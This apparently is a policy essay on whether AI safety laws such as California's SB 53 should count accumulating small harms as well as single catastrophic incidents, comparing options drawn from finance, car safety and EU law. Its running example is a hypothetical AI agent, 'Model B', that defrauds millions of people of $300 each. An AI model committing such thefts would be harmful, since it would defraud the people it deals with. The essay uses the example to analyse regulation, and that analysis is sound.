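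Brookings presents the law as a first step, in which California starts with transparency and gathers evidence for later regulation. That is a good reason to start with disclosure but a poor reason for the single-incident clause, because developers will disclose evidence only about the risks in the definition. After several years, the state should know a good deal about how companies test for weapons assistance, but little more than it does now about whether AI agents commit large numbers of small thefts. Waiting longer for this law to produce that evidence would not help the legislature.

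### Reasons against the limit

Critics of the single-incident limit say that a law meant to prevent large harms from AI should treat 51 separate deaths over a year the same as 51 deaths in one night. Gomez and colleagues criticize SB 53 because it has no provision for adding up harm from separate incidents. They contrast it with cybersecurity, where analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to recognize a serious campaign from observations that each look minor.

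The clause can also reward precautions that don't prevent small thefts. Suppose Model B's developer limits each payment the agent can handle to $10,000. A billion-dollar theft in one incident becomes far less likely, and the developer can present the limit in its framework as a successful safeguard, even though the $300 thefts continue as before.

Defenders of the limit can reply that governments often treat sudden and scattered deaths differently. Federal investigators examine every civil plane crash in the United States but only a few road crashes, although road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year and plane crashes kill far fewer. This doesn't mean that road deaths don't matter, because another federal agency counts them all and sets safety standards for cars. The comparison therefore supports a separate law for catastrophes only if someone is also counting the small harms.

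For AI, hardly anyone except the developer can do the counting. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about attackers and society's weak points. When a power grid fails, the public finds out without the developer's help. But each of Model B's victims sees one odd invoice, and only the company's logs might reveal that the same agent sent them all. The state laws therefore require no search in the cases where the developer's information matters most. The same problem arose with psychological harm in the ten-incident test, where several companies could each see only part of the harm.

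A duty to search may require companies to read more of what people tell their chatbots. Users who discuss an illness or a divorce might reasonably prefer that nobody track what they say, and Anthropic's study of disempowerment looked only at single transcripts to protect privacy. This objection applies most strongly to conversations. When an agent sends invoices and collects money, a company can check the records of its actions for theft without reading anyone's private conversations.

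Critics also object that the limit leaves risks outside it to companies' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 0% on whether it states an acceptable level of risk in numbers, as severity multiplied by probability. It found that the framework gave vague figures for severe harm, no probabilities, and no tolerance for any particular risk.

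Anterola and colleagues give an example of how much voluntary policies can differ. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, were tested on the same simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the full attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 in the later of two evaluations. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 at its High level, added safeguards and set up a restricted access program. Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered nothing in it despite the higher score, though Anthropic could still restrict the model by choice. If companies differ this much over hacking, which they can test, they will probably differ more over harms that appear only in use.

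SB 53 gives voluntary promises some force, since the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that departs from its own published framework. But as Anterola and colleagues note, the act does not penalize a developer for missing a standard shared by all companies. A company that added accumulating harm to its framework could be fined for breaking that promise, while a competitor that left the subject out could not, so lawyers will usually advise companies to omit it.

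### Thresholds based on expected harm

Most of this dispute assumes that someone has to decide what counts as an incident. A threshold based on expected harm doesn't require that decision. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable risk. The simplest way to calculate expected harm is to multiply the severity of each possible harm by its probability and add the results.

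A model with a 1% chance each year of causing one $2 billion disaster has an expected harm of 0.01 × $2 billion, or $20 million a year. Model B's thefts are practically certain, so its expected harm is the full $1.5 billion, 75 times as much. The disaster would need a 75% yearly chance to match it. Yet under the state laws only the disaster could be a catastrophic risk, provided that it involved listed conduct and that a 1% chance was "material". Model B's expected harm would be the same if it stole the $1.5 billion in one theft, so the comparison doesn't depend on how a court would count the incidents.

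Regulators have added up scenarios like this before. The US Federal Aviation Administration used to set separate limits on the danger from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch, each at 30 expected casualties per million launches. In 2016 it replaced them with a combined limit of 100 per million, close to their sum. An operator can now accept more danger from debris if it reduces the danger from toxic gas.

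In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues apply the idea to AI-assisted cybercrime. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and then estimate how much AI adds to what would have happened without it. Their figures describe a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview that anyone can use through a public interface.

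| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | About $7 million |

Across ten types of attack, the total harm is $67.9 billion a year, and 73% of it comes from the low-skill, high-volume types. Only two types cause more than $1 billion of harm in a typical successful attack, and together they account for about $10 million a year, less than 0.02% of the total. On these figures, a law that covered only billion-dollar incidents would miss almost all the harm.

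That result depends heavily on the paper's assumptions. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures to fit the estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, and they say the dominance of small attacks is a modeling choice rather than a finding. They also assumed that AI adds little to the most sophisticated attacks and does nothing to help defenders. With $100 billion as the starting estimate, the total falls to $13.6 billion. If better defenses cancelled all the added harm from low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

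The paper compares its totals with SB 53's $1 billion but notes that they measure different things, since its totals are yearly sums and SB 53's figure is a test for a single incident. Its purpose is to work out how strong safeguards must be. To bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. Auditors could then test whether the company's identity checks and monitoring achieved this.

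The main difficulty is estimating the probabilities. Koessler and colleagues think that risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, and recommend that companies use them to help set capability thresholds. They also warn that a company can choose low estimates. Lowering an estimate from 1% to 0.1% cuts the calculated expected harm by 90%, and outsiders could not easily prove the lower figure wrong. The period covered is also a problem, because a limit on harm over 12 months might suit a company's business cycle but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

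The same weakness matters less for harm that happens often. Anterola and colleagues could not produce a figure for biological attacks because successful sophisticated ones are so rare that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against. The total for fraud is also uncertain. Complaints to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate, which also includes spending on defense. But fraud happens every day, so researchers can improve that estimate with surveys and bank records. Expected harm is therefore easier to calculate for the frequent harms that the single-incident clause leaves out than for the engineered pandemics it was written for.

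### Why one large event might count for more

Many people would rather accept a certain loss of $20 million than a 1% chance of losing $2 billion, and they have several reasons.

One argument for the limit is that some disasters are irreversible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) explains that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, which leads some researchers to prioritize preventing unlikely but extreme events, alongside work on current harms. That reasoning applies much more to human extinction than to an accident with 51 casualties. It also applies to some gradual harms. The risks that the paper classes as accumulative include people growing too dependent on AI to manage without it and present-day values becoming permanently fixed.

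A sudden event can also overwhelm the people who respond to it. If 60 victims of a nerve agent reach one hospital in a night, the staff may run out of antidote, and patients may die whom they could have saved if one had arrived each week. A count of deaths already reflects this, but the state threshold counts a death and a serious injury as one casualty each, so the total would be 60 either way. There is therefore a case for giving the sudden event extra weight under the state laws' measure.

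Losses that happen at once are harder to bear than the same losses spread out. Suppose an insurer covers 100 power companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $2 billion loss, so it should expect to pay about $2 billion a year on average. If the companies' risks are independent, it will pay roughly that over time, though some years will be worse than others. If they all run the same model with the same flaw, the average is the same, but the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $200 billion at once, which would bankrupt it. But this danger comes from many companies sharing a model, and Model B's victims share one too. An update that made the agent steal more often would affect all its users' accounts on the same day.

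These reasons justify giving large events some extra weight, and the amount matters. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule that accepts an accident with 10 deaths at a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 a year, one with 100 deaths at up to 1 in 10 million, and one with 1,000 deaths at up to 1 in a billion. A rule based on expected deaths alone, with the same limit for 10 deaths, would allow 1 in a million for 100 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 1,000. The Dutch rule in effect weights an accident by the square of its death toll.

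Applied to money, a squared weight would reverse the earlier comparison. The 1% chance of a $2 billion disaster would count about 89,000 times as much as all Model B's thefts together, instead of one seventy-fifth as much. The two would count equally if each loss were raised to the power of about 1.27. A legislator should therefore worry more about the disaster if they accept anything like the Dutch rule, but more about Model B if they weight large losses only slightly more than in proportion to their size. Practice in other industries doesn't settle how heavily to weight large losses, because the yearly probability they accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

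The single-incident clause goes further than even the Dutch formula, which gives small accidents some weight. The clause gives every incident below the threshold zero weight, however many there are, so 10,000 thefts of $900 million each would not add up to a catastrophic risk.

Regulators who pay special attention to large accidents usually also limit the risk to each individual. Koessler and colleagues found that many industries set a group limit, on the chance that a single event kills several people, and an individual limit, on the chance that any one person dies. The individual limit is often one in a million a year, and it protects people who live near a plant that never has a major accident but slowly poisons its neighbors. The state AI laws have a rough equivalent of the group limit but not of the individual one.

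## Ways to write a threshold that counts accumulating harm

To cover accumulating harm, a legislature could loosen the counting rule and leave the rest of the definition of catastrophic risk alone, or write a new duty that doesn't depend on counting incidents. Laws on theft, banking, cars and chatbots could serve as templates for both approaches. Model B, the imaginary agent that steals $300 from each of 5 million people in a year, is a good test of the six options below because its conduct is already on the states' list.

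### A series of related incidents

The smallest change would make the enacted text cover harm from "a single incident or a series of related incidents". That would restore much of the coverage California removed in 2025 when it deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". But the new wording only helps if people can tell which incidents are related, and existing laws use different tests for that.

Under California's theft statute, prosecutors can add up thefts from several victims and charge grand theft if the thief acted on "one intention, one general impulse, and one plan". By that standard, the $1.5 billion would count together if one gang had set Model B running, but not if thousands of unconnected users had, as in the original example.

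The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes a wider view. Since 2023 it has required listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, and it defines an incident to include a series of related intrusions. When it adopted the rule, it gave the example of several attackers exploiting the same weakness in one company's systems. By analogy, Model B's thefts would be related because they all depend on the same flaw in the model, even though its users have never met. A drafter who wanted that result could define incidents as related "if the same model engages in the same kind of conduct, whether or not its users act together".

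Companies would object that they can't know in advance which acts a court will call related. This uncertainty matters little for planning, because a developer writing its framework would only have to ask whether its model could commit the same crime many times. It matters more for incident reports, because the 15-day reporting period has to start at some point in the series. A statute could start it when the developer has reason to believe that the total has passed the threshold. New York's original act worked roughly that way, but a developer that hears from few victims may never have reason to believe the threshold has been passed.

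### A shared cause within a time limit

EU financial law has a more exact rule for combining incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) fills in the details of the Digital Operational Resilience Act. It requires banks and other financial firms to treat several small computer failures as one major incident if all of these are true:

- the failures happened at least twice within six months;
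- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they meet the test for a major incident.

Firms must check for such repeats every month. The rule exempts the smallest firms and some other categories.

A major incident is one that affects critical services and passes at least two thresholds. A malicious break-in that may lead to data losses needs no second threshold. The thresholds are low by the standards of the AI laws. They include repeated complaints from different customers, more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 10% of the service's clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more EU countries, and costs above €100,000. Those costs include lost revenue and compensation to customers, so the regulation covers losses that SB 53's word "property" may leave out.

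Suppose a bank with 2 million clients has a faulty payment system that fails in March and again in June. Each failure locks out a different 60,000 clients for an hour and costs €60,000, so neither passes either threshold. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, so the bank must report them as one major incident. A related regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), requires the bank to give the information in aggregated form. The Commission's reason is that repeated small failures can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) shows that EU cybersecurity law has nearly the same rule for cloud providers, search engines, social networks and others.

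An AI law could borrow the wording: "Incidents with the same apparent root cause count as one incident if they occur within six months and together meet the threshold." If the threshold stayed at $1 billion, this rule would not cover Model B, which steals about $4.1 million a day, or $750 million in six months. A twelve-month limit would cover it, since its thefts would reach $1 billion in about eight months.

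Drafters can also limit the gap between incidents, for example to 30 days, without limiting the length of the series. Model B commits a theft about every six seconds, so the series would never break and all 5 million thefts would count.

A bank can trace failures in its own computers, but an AI developer hears about only a few of the people its model has cheated, so it may be unable to add up the losses. The EU regulation deals with a milder form of this problem by requiring firms to estimate figures they cannot determine. Suppose the developer's agents send 200 million invoices a month. If it checked a random 100,000 and found 208 false ones from Model B, it could estimate about 416,000 thefts for the month, or $125 million. This estimate would be accurate enough for a threshold, but the developer could make it only by checking a sample.

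### A report when the rate changes

Neither clause works well for a standing condition, such as distress among chatbot users, which has no separate incidents to combine. Gomez and colleagues propose a method that banks use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month, measures it against a baseline, and issues an alert when losses fall outside a set tolerance. Under this method, the reportable event is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm. They knew of no AI framework that worked this way.

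EU payment rules give such a tolerance legal consequences. A payment firm may skip the extra identity check on an online card payment of up to €100 only while its fraud rate on such payments is no higher than 0.13%. If the rate rises above 0.13%, the firm must tell its regulator, and if it stays above for two consecutive quarters, the firm must resume the check.

For AI, the wording might be: "A developer shall report within 15 days if the monthly rate of a listed harm exceeds the alert level." The calculation could go like this for the developer whose agents send 200 million invoices a month:

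1. Over the past year, it has confirmed an average of 20,000 false invoices a month. The baseline is 100 per million.
2. The monthly rate has varied around that average with a standard deviation of 8 per million.
3. The law sets the alert level three standard deviations above the baseline, at 100 + 3 × 8 = 124 per million.
4. The developer releases Model B, which adds about 417,000 false invoices a month. The rate rises to about 2,200 per million, and the developer has to report after the first month.

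It would have to report even if it could confirm only one in 50 of the new thefts, because the measured rate would still be about 142 per million.

The method can fail badly when harm is high but steady. If the developer starts measuring after Model B has been stealing for a year, the thefts are part of the baseline and nothing looks abnormal. The method can also miss slow growth. If the rate rises by 3% a month and the developer always compares it with the average of the previous twelve months, it is never more than about 21% above that average. An alert set at 24% above the baseline would never trigger, even though the rate doubles in two years.

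A fixed baseline year would catch the slow rise in the eighth month, and an absolute ceiling would catch the steady harm. Gomez and colleagues list crossings of a fixed threshold as a possible trigger, along with sudden spikes and sustained increases. Lawmakers would again face the difficulty of choosing a number for the ceiling, but the law would need it only as a backstop.

This approach also works when the measurement error is steady, which matters for psychological harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned of false alarms. Suppose false alarms consistently account for 0.05 percentage points. If the measured rate then rose to 0.09%, the true rate would have doubled, from 0.02% to 0.04%. The comparison would not be valid if OpenAI changed its detection system between measurements, so a rule would have to require companies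 to run the old and new systems side by side for a while.

### Counts with no threshold

A legislature can also require companies to report numbers regularly without setting a limit. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text of SB 243, requires companion chatbot operators to report, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention must post the data online.

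The legislature weakened this measure while the bill was pending. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the July 2025 version would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second figure would have measured the chatbot's conduct. Referrals mostly measure the company's response, so a careful company that notices every user in crisis will report a larger number than one that notices hardly any. The report may include only the items the act lists, and the number of users isn't one of them, so a reader who sees 100,000 referrals won't learn whether the company has 2 million users or 200 million.

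US car-safety law has a fuller version. After a series of fatal failures of Firestone tires, many of them on Ford Explorers, Congress passed a law in 2000 that led to quarterly early-warning reports. Larger manufacturers send the federal road-safety regulator counts of customer complaints, warranty claims and property-damage claims for each model and type of component, and details of each claim or notice of a death or injury. They don't have to decide first whether 400 complaints about a brake are one incident or 400.

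Such a law for AI agents might read: "Every three months, a developer shall report, for each model, how many of its agents' transactions a user, victim or payment company has reported as theft." If 2% of Model B's victims complained to someone who could pass the complaint on, the developer would report about 25,000 thefts a quarter. Officials could see that this was unusual once they had another developer's figures for comparison.

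The serious objection is that without a threshold, nobody is obliged to act on the number. The US car regulator received early-warning data for years while a defective ignition switch in General Motors cars kept killing people. A compensation fund later accepted 124 deaths as linked to the switch, and in 2015 the US transportation department's inspector general criticized how the regulator had checked and analyzed its data. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) similarly concludes that reporting systems with no deliberate step for combining reports seem to have had little effect beyond the individual cases.

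Published counts let outsiders do the analysis when the agency doesn't. More importantly, they provide the baseline needed to set an alert level later. Gomez and colleagues likewise put agreed categories first, then continuous monitoring, then tolerances.

### A named harm

Lawmakers can take one kind of accumulating harm out of the general definition and write separate rules for it, as Utah's HB 286 would have done. A January 2026 version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), kept a single-incident definition of catastrophic risk much like California's and added "child safety risk". The term applied to developers' chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. It covered the risk that such a chatbot would behave in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly injuring or killing a child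 or causing the child severe emotional distress. Harm to one child was enough to meet this definition. Large developers would have had to publish a child protection plan and report child safety incidents within 15 days.

The bill failed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on February 12 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill". UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the House then set the bill aside without a final vote, and that the White House statement gave no legal reason. The legislative session closed on March 6, and KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* described the bill as dead "for now".

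California had more success with a law that covers only children. On September 10, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law requires companies that let children use companion chatbots to assess the risks before they release a new or substantially modified one, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* adds that they must also commission independent child safety audits and repeat the risk assessment every year.

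SB 1119 also sets limits similar to those on radiation exposure. Unless a parent changes the setting, a child can use a companion chatbot for no more than one hour without a break and two hours a day. The legislature chose the daily limit even though nobody has shown that harm begins at two hours. Regulators did much the same for low doses of radiation, but they had far more evidence about the effects of high doses.

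The EU has gone further for one harm, AI-generated intimate imagery, with a ban that has applied since December 2, 2026. Under a ban, officials don't need to count images to see whether they reach a threshold, so they don't have to treat millions of Grok images as one incident.

None of these laws would cover Model B, because no legislature has named automated theft as a separate category. A legislature could write: "A developer shall assess and reduce the risk that its model, without meaningful human oversight, takes money from any person by deception." One victim would then be enough, and nobody would have to calculate total losses.

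The weakness of a list of named harms is that legislators usually add to it after the damage is done. Users began making the Grok images in late December 2025, and the EU ban applied eleven months later. That is quick for a legislature, but X had already restricted the feature by then. Pairing the list with regular counts would partly address this, since the counts might show a new kind of harm growing before it makes the news. The Utah and California results might suggest that a narrow child-safety law passes more easily than one tied to frontier AI regulation, but two cases are little evidence, especially since the White House objected to the Utah bill as a whole.

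### An open standard with official guidance

A law can leave out amounts and counting rules and let an agency explain over time what the law covers. A US state law might require developers to assess "significant harm to the public, whether it arises suddenly or builds up", and direct the state's AI office to publish examples. The EU's definition of systemic risk works this way, and the Code of Practice provides guidance.

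Nothing in the EU definition prevents Model B's thefts from being counted together, but the developer could argue that such thefts are not specific to the most capable models. The AI Office could settle that argument without new legislation by publishing guidance that includes an example of an agent stealing small sums from many people and explains whether the office considers the risk systemic.

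Developers can fairly complain that they might learn what the law required only after breaking it. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not define "incident," even though companies' duty to report depends on the word, so they had to wait for an official explanation. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), which reproduces a September 2025 draft of the Commission's guidance on serious incidents, acknowledges the missing definition and adds that other EU laws use the word in ways suited to their own sectors.

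The usual remedy is a safe harbor, under which a company that follows the published guidance is treated as meeting the standard until the guidance changes. The Code of Practice comes close to this for companies that sign it. In the United States, a safe harbor would suit New York better than California, because New York's office can already make rules on reporting, while California's agencies have little power to explain what an incident is.

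### What the options would cover

Model B is only one kind of accumulating harm. The Grok images and the distress among chatbot users give different results.

| Option | Model B | Grok images | Distress among chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related series | Covered if a shared flaw is enough | Not covered, because the conduct isn't listed | Not covered, for the same reason |
| Shared cause, time limit | Covered with 12 months, not with six | Not covered | Not covered |
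| Change in rate | Covered if the thefts start or rise after the baseline | Covered if the company tracks such images | Covered only if the rate rises |
| Counts | Counted as far as victims complain | Counted if the law names them | Partly, through crisis referrals |
| Named harm | Not covered until a law names automated theft | Covered by the EU ban | Partly, for children in California |
| Open standard | Probably covered | Probably covered | Depends on the developer's judgment and the guidance |

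Counts cover all three to some extent and are the easiest to add to existing laws because they don't change the definition of catastrophe.

### Who holds the data

Under each option, someone has to be able to see many small harms together. The developer is usually best placed to do this because it has the logs, but not if it has released a model that anyone can download and run. If Model B were such a model, its developer would know no more about the thefts than newspapers had reported. Banks and payment companies would see the payments, but they might not know that an AI agent had sent the invoices.

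A state that relied only on developers' reports would miss patterns of harm that appear in no company's records. Gomez and colleagues point out that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign in their test, and that even access to every developer's records would not have revealed it.

### Finding group harms in individual reports

Complaints from the public can fill part of the gap. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents a statistical test that uses such reports to find groups that suffer more harm from a system than others do. The test requires knowing each group's share of the system's users, which it compares with the group's share of the reports.

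Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users, and the staff of a reporting database look for groups whose share of reports is more than twice their share of users. For teenagers, that means more than 20% of reports. After each new report, the staff check whether the number from teenagers exceeds 20% of all reports so far plus a margin for chance. The margin shrinks as a proportion of the total as more reports arrive. The staff do the same for every other group, and they use a wider margin when there are more groups.

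The margin allows for repeated checking, so the staff can run the test after every report without raising the chance of a false alarm above the level they chose. With an ordinary significance test, anyone who checks often enough will eventually get a significant result by luck. If teenagers really file 30% of reports, and the staff test 20 groups and accept a 10% chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them, the most cautious version of the test would flag teenagers after roughly 525 reports.

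To infer harm from reports, the staff must assume how readily different groups report it. If teenagers file at most 1.25 times as many reports as users in general for the same amount of harm, a flag at twice their share means their risk is at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times the average. If they file twice as many, the flag doesn't show that their risk is above average.

Dai and colleagues tried the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided the reports into 29 groups by age and sex and went through them in the order they arrived in 2021. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the size of the difference it was set to detect. Those flags would have come between February 22 and April 20, before published studies confirmed the pattern. The researchers already knew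 to look for myocarditis, but they suggest that early case studies could have prompted a database manager to look for it at the time.

The test detects unequal harm, so it misses harm that affects every group alike. If Model B chose its victims at random, no age group or region would stand out, however many people it robbed. A fraud agency could adapt the method by grouping complaints by the developer whose agent sent the invoice. If one developer's agents sent 2% of all invoices and accounted for 10% of the complaints, the test would flag that developer. Dai and colleagues do not propose this use, and it would work only if victims or their banks could tell which agent had sent an invoice.

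### Which baseline to use

Lawmakers also have to decide whether to subtract harm that would have happened anyway. Criminals sent false invoices long before AI agents existed. If 2 million of Model B's 5 million victims would have lost $300 to some other fraud, the model added 3 million thefts totaling $900 million, which is below the states' threshold.

SB 53 does not require subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway, because it requires only that the model "materially" contributed to the harm. Anterola and colleagues do subtract it when they calculate expected harm from AI-assisted cybercrime. Subtraction better measures what AI has changed, but the amount to subtract is a guess, and a developer will tend to guess high. An agency could publish one baseline for all developers, such as the amount of invoice fraud per million invoices in 2024. Otherwise, as Gomez and colleagues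 warn, each developer in effect sets its own.

### Several developers, one harm

If criminals spread the same frauds evenly across agents from three companies, each company's share would be $500 million, below the $1 billion threshold. The problem is worse for distress among chatbot users, because one person may talk to two chatbots in the same week.

In 1980 California's supreme court faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that had caused cancer in daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Many manufacturers had sold the drug, and the victims could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them sue manufacturers that together had sold a substantial share of the drug, and made each liable in proportion to its market share.

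A reporting duty can be simpler because it doesn't assign blame. Every developer would report its own counts in the same categories, and the agency would add up the counts and notify all developers when the total passed a threshold. Each developer would then have to assess its own contribution. Developers would first have to agree on common definitions, since their existing ones don't match.

### Privacy

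SB 243 bars operators from including any personal information about users in their reports. This protects users and leaves out little useful information as long as the report is a single total. Reports that compared groups of users would be more useful, but a company would need to know who belongs to each group, and many people would rather not tell a chatbot their age. SB 1119 partly resolves this problem in California by requiring operators either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections for children.

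Following people over time is more intrusive. Under SB 243, companies report the number of referrals, so 40,000 referrals could mean 40,000 people referred once each or 1,000 people referred 40 times each. Those cases call for very different responses, and a company can tell them apart only by linking each user's conversations over the year. A law could let the company link accounts inside its own systems, require it to delete the links after the yearly report, and have it publish both the number of referrals and the number of people. The company would still have to keep a record for months of which users had talked about suicide, and a leak or a court order could expose that record.
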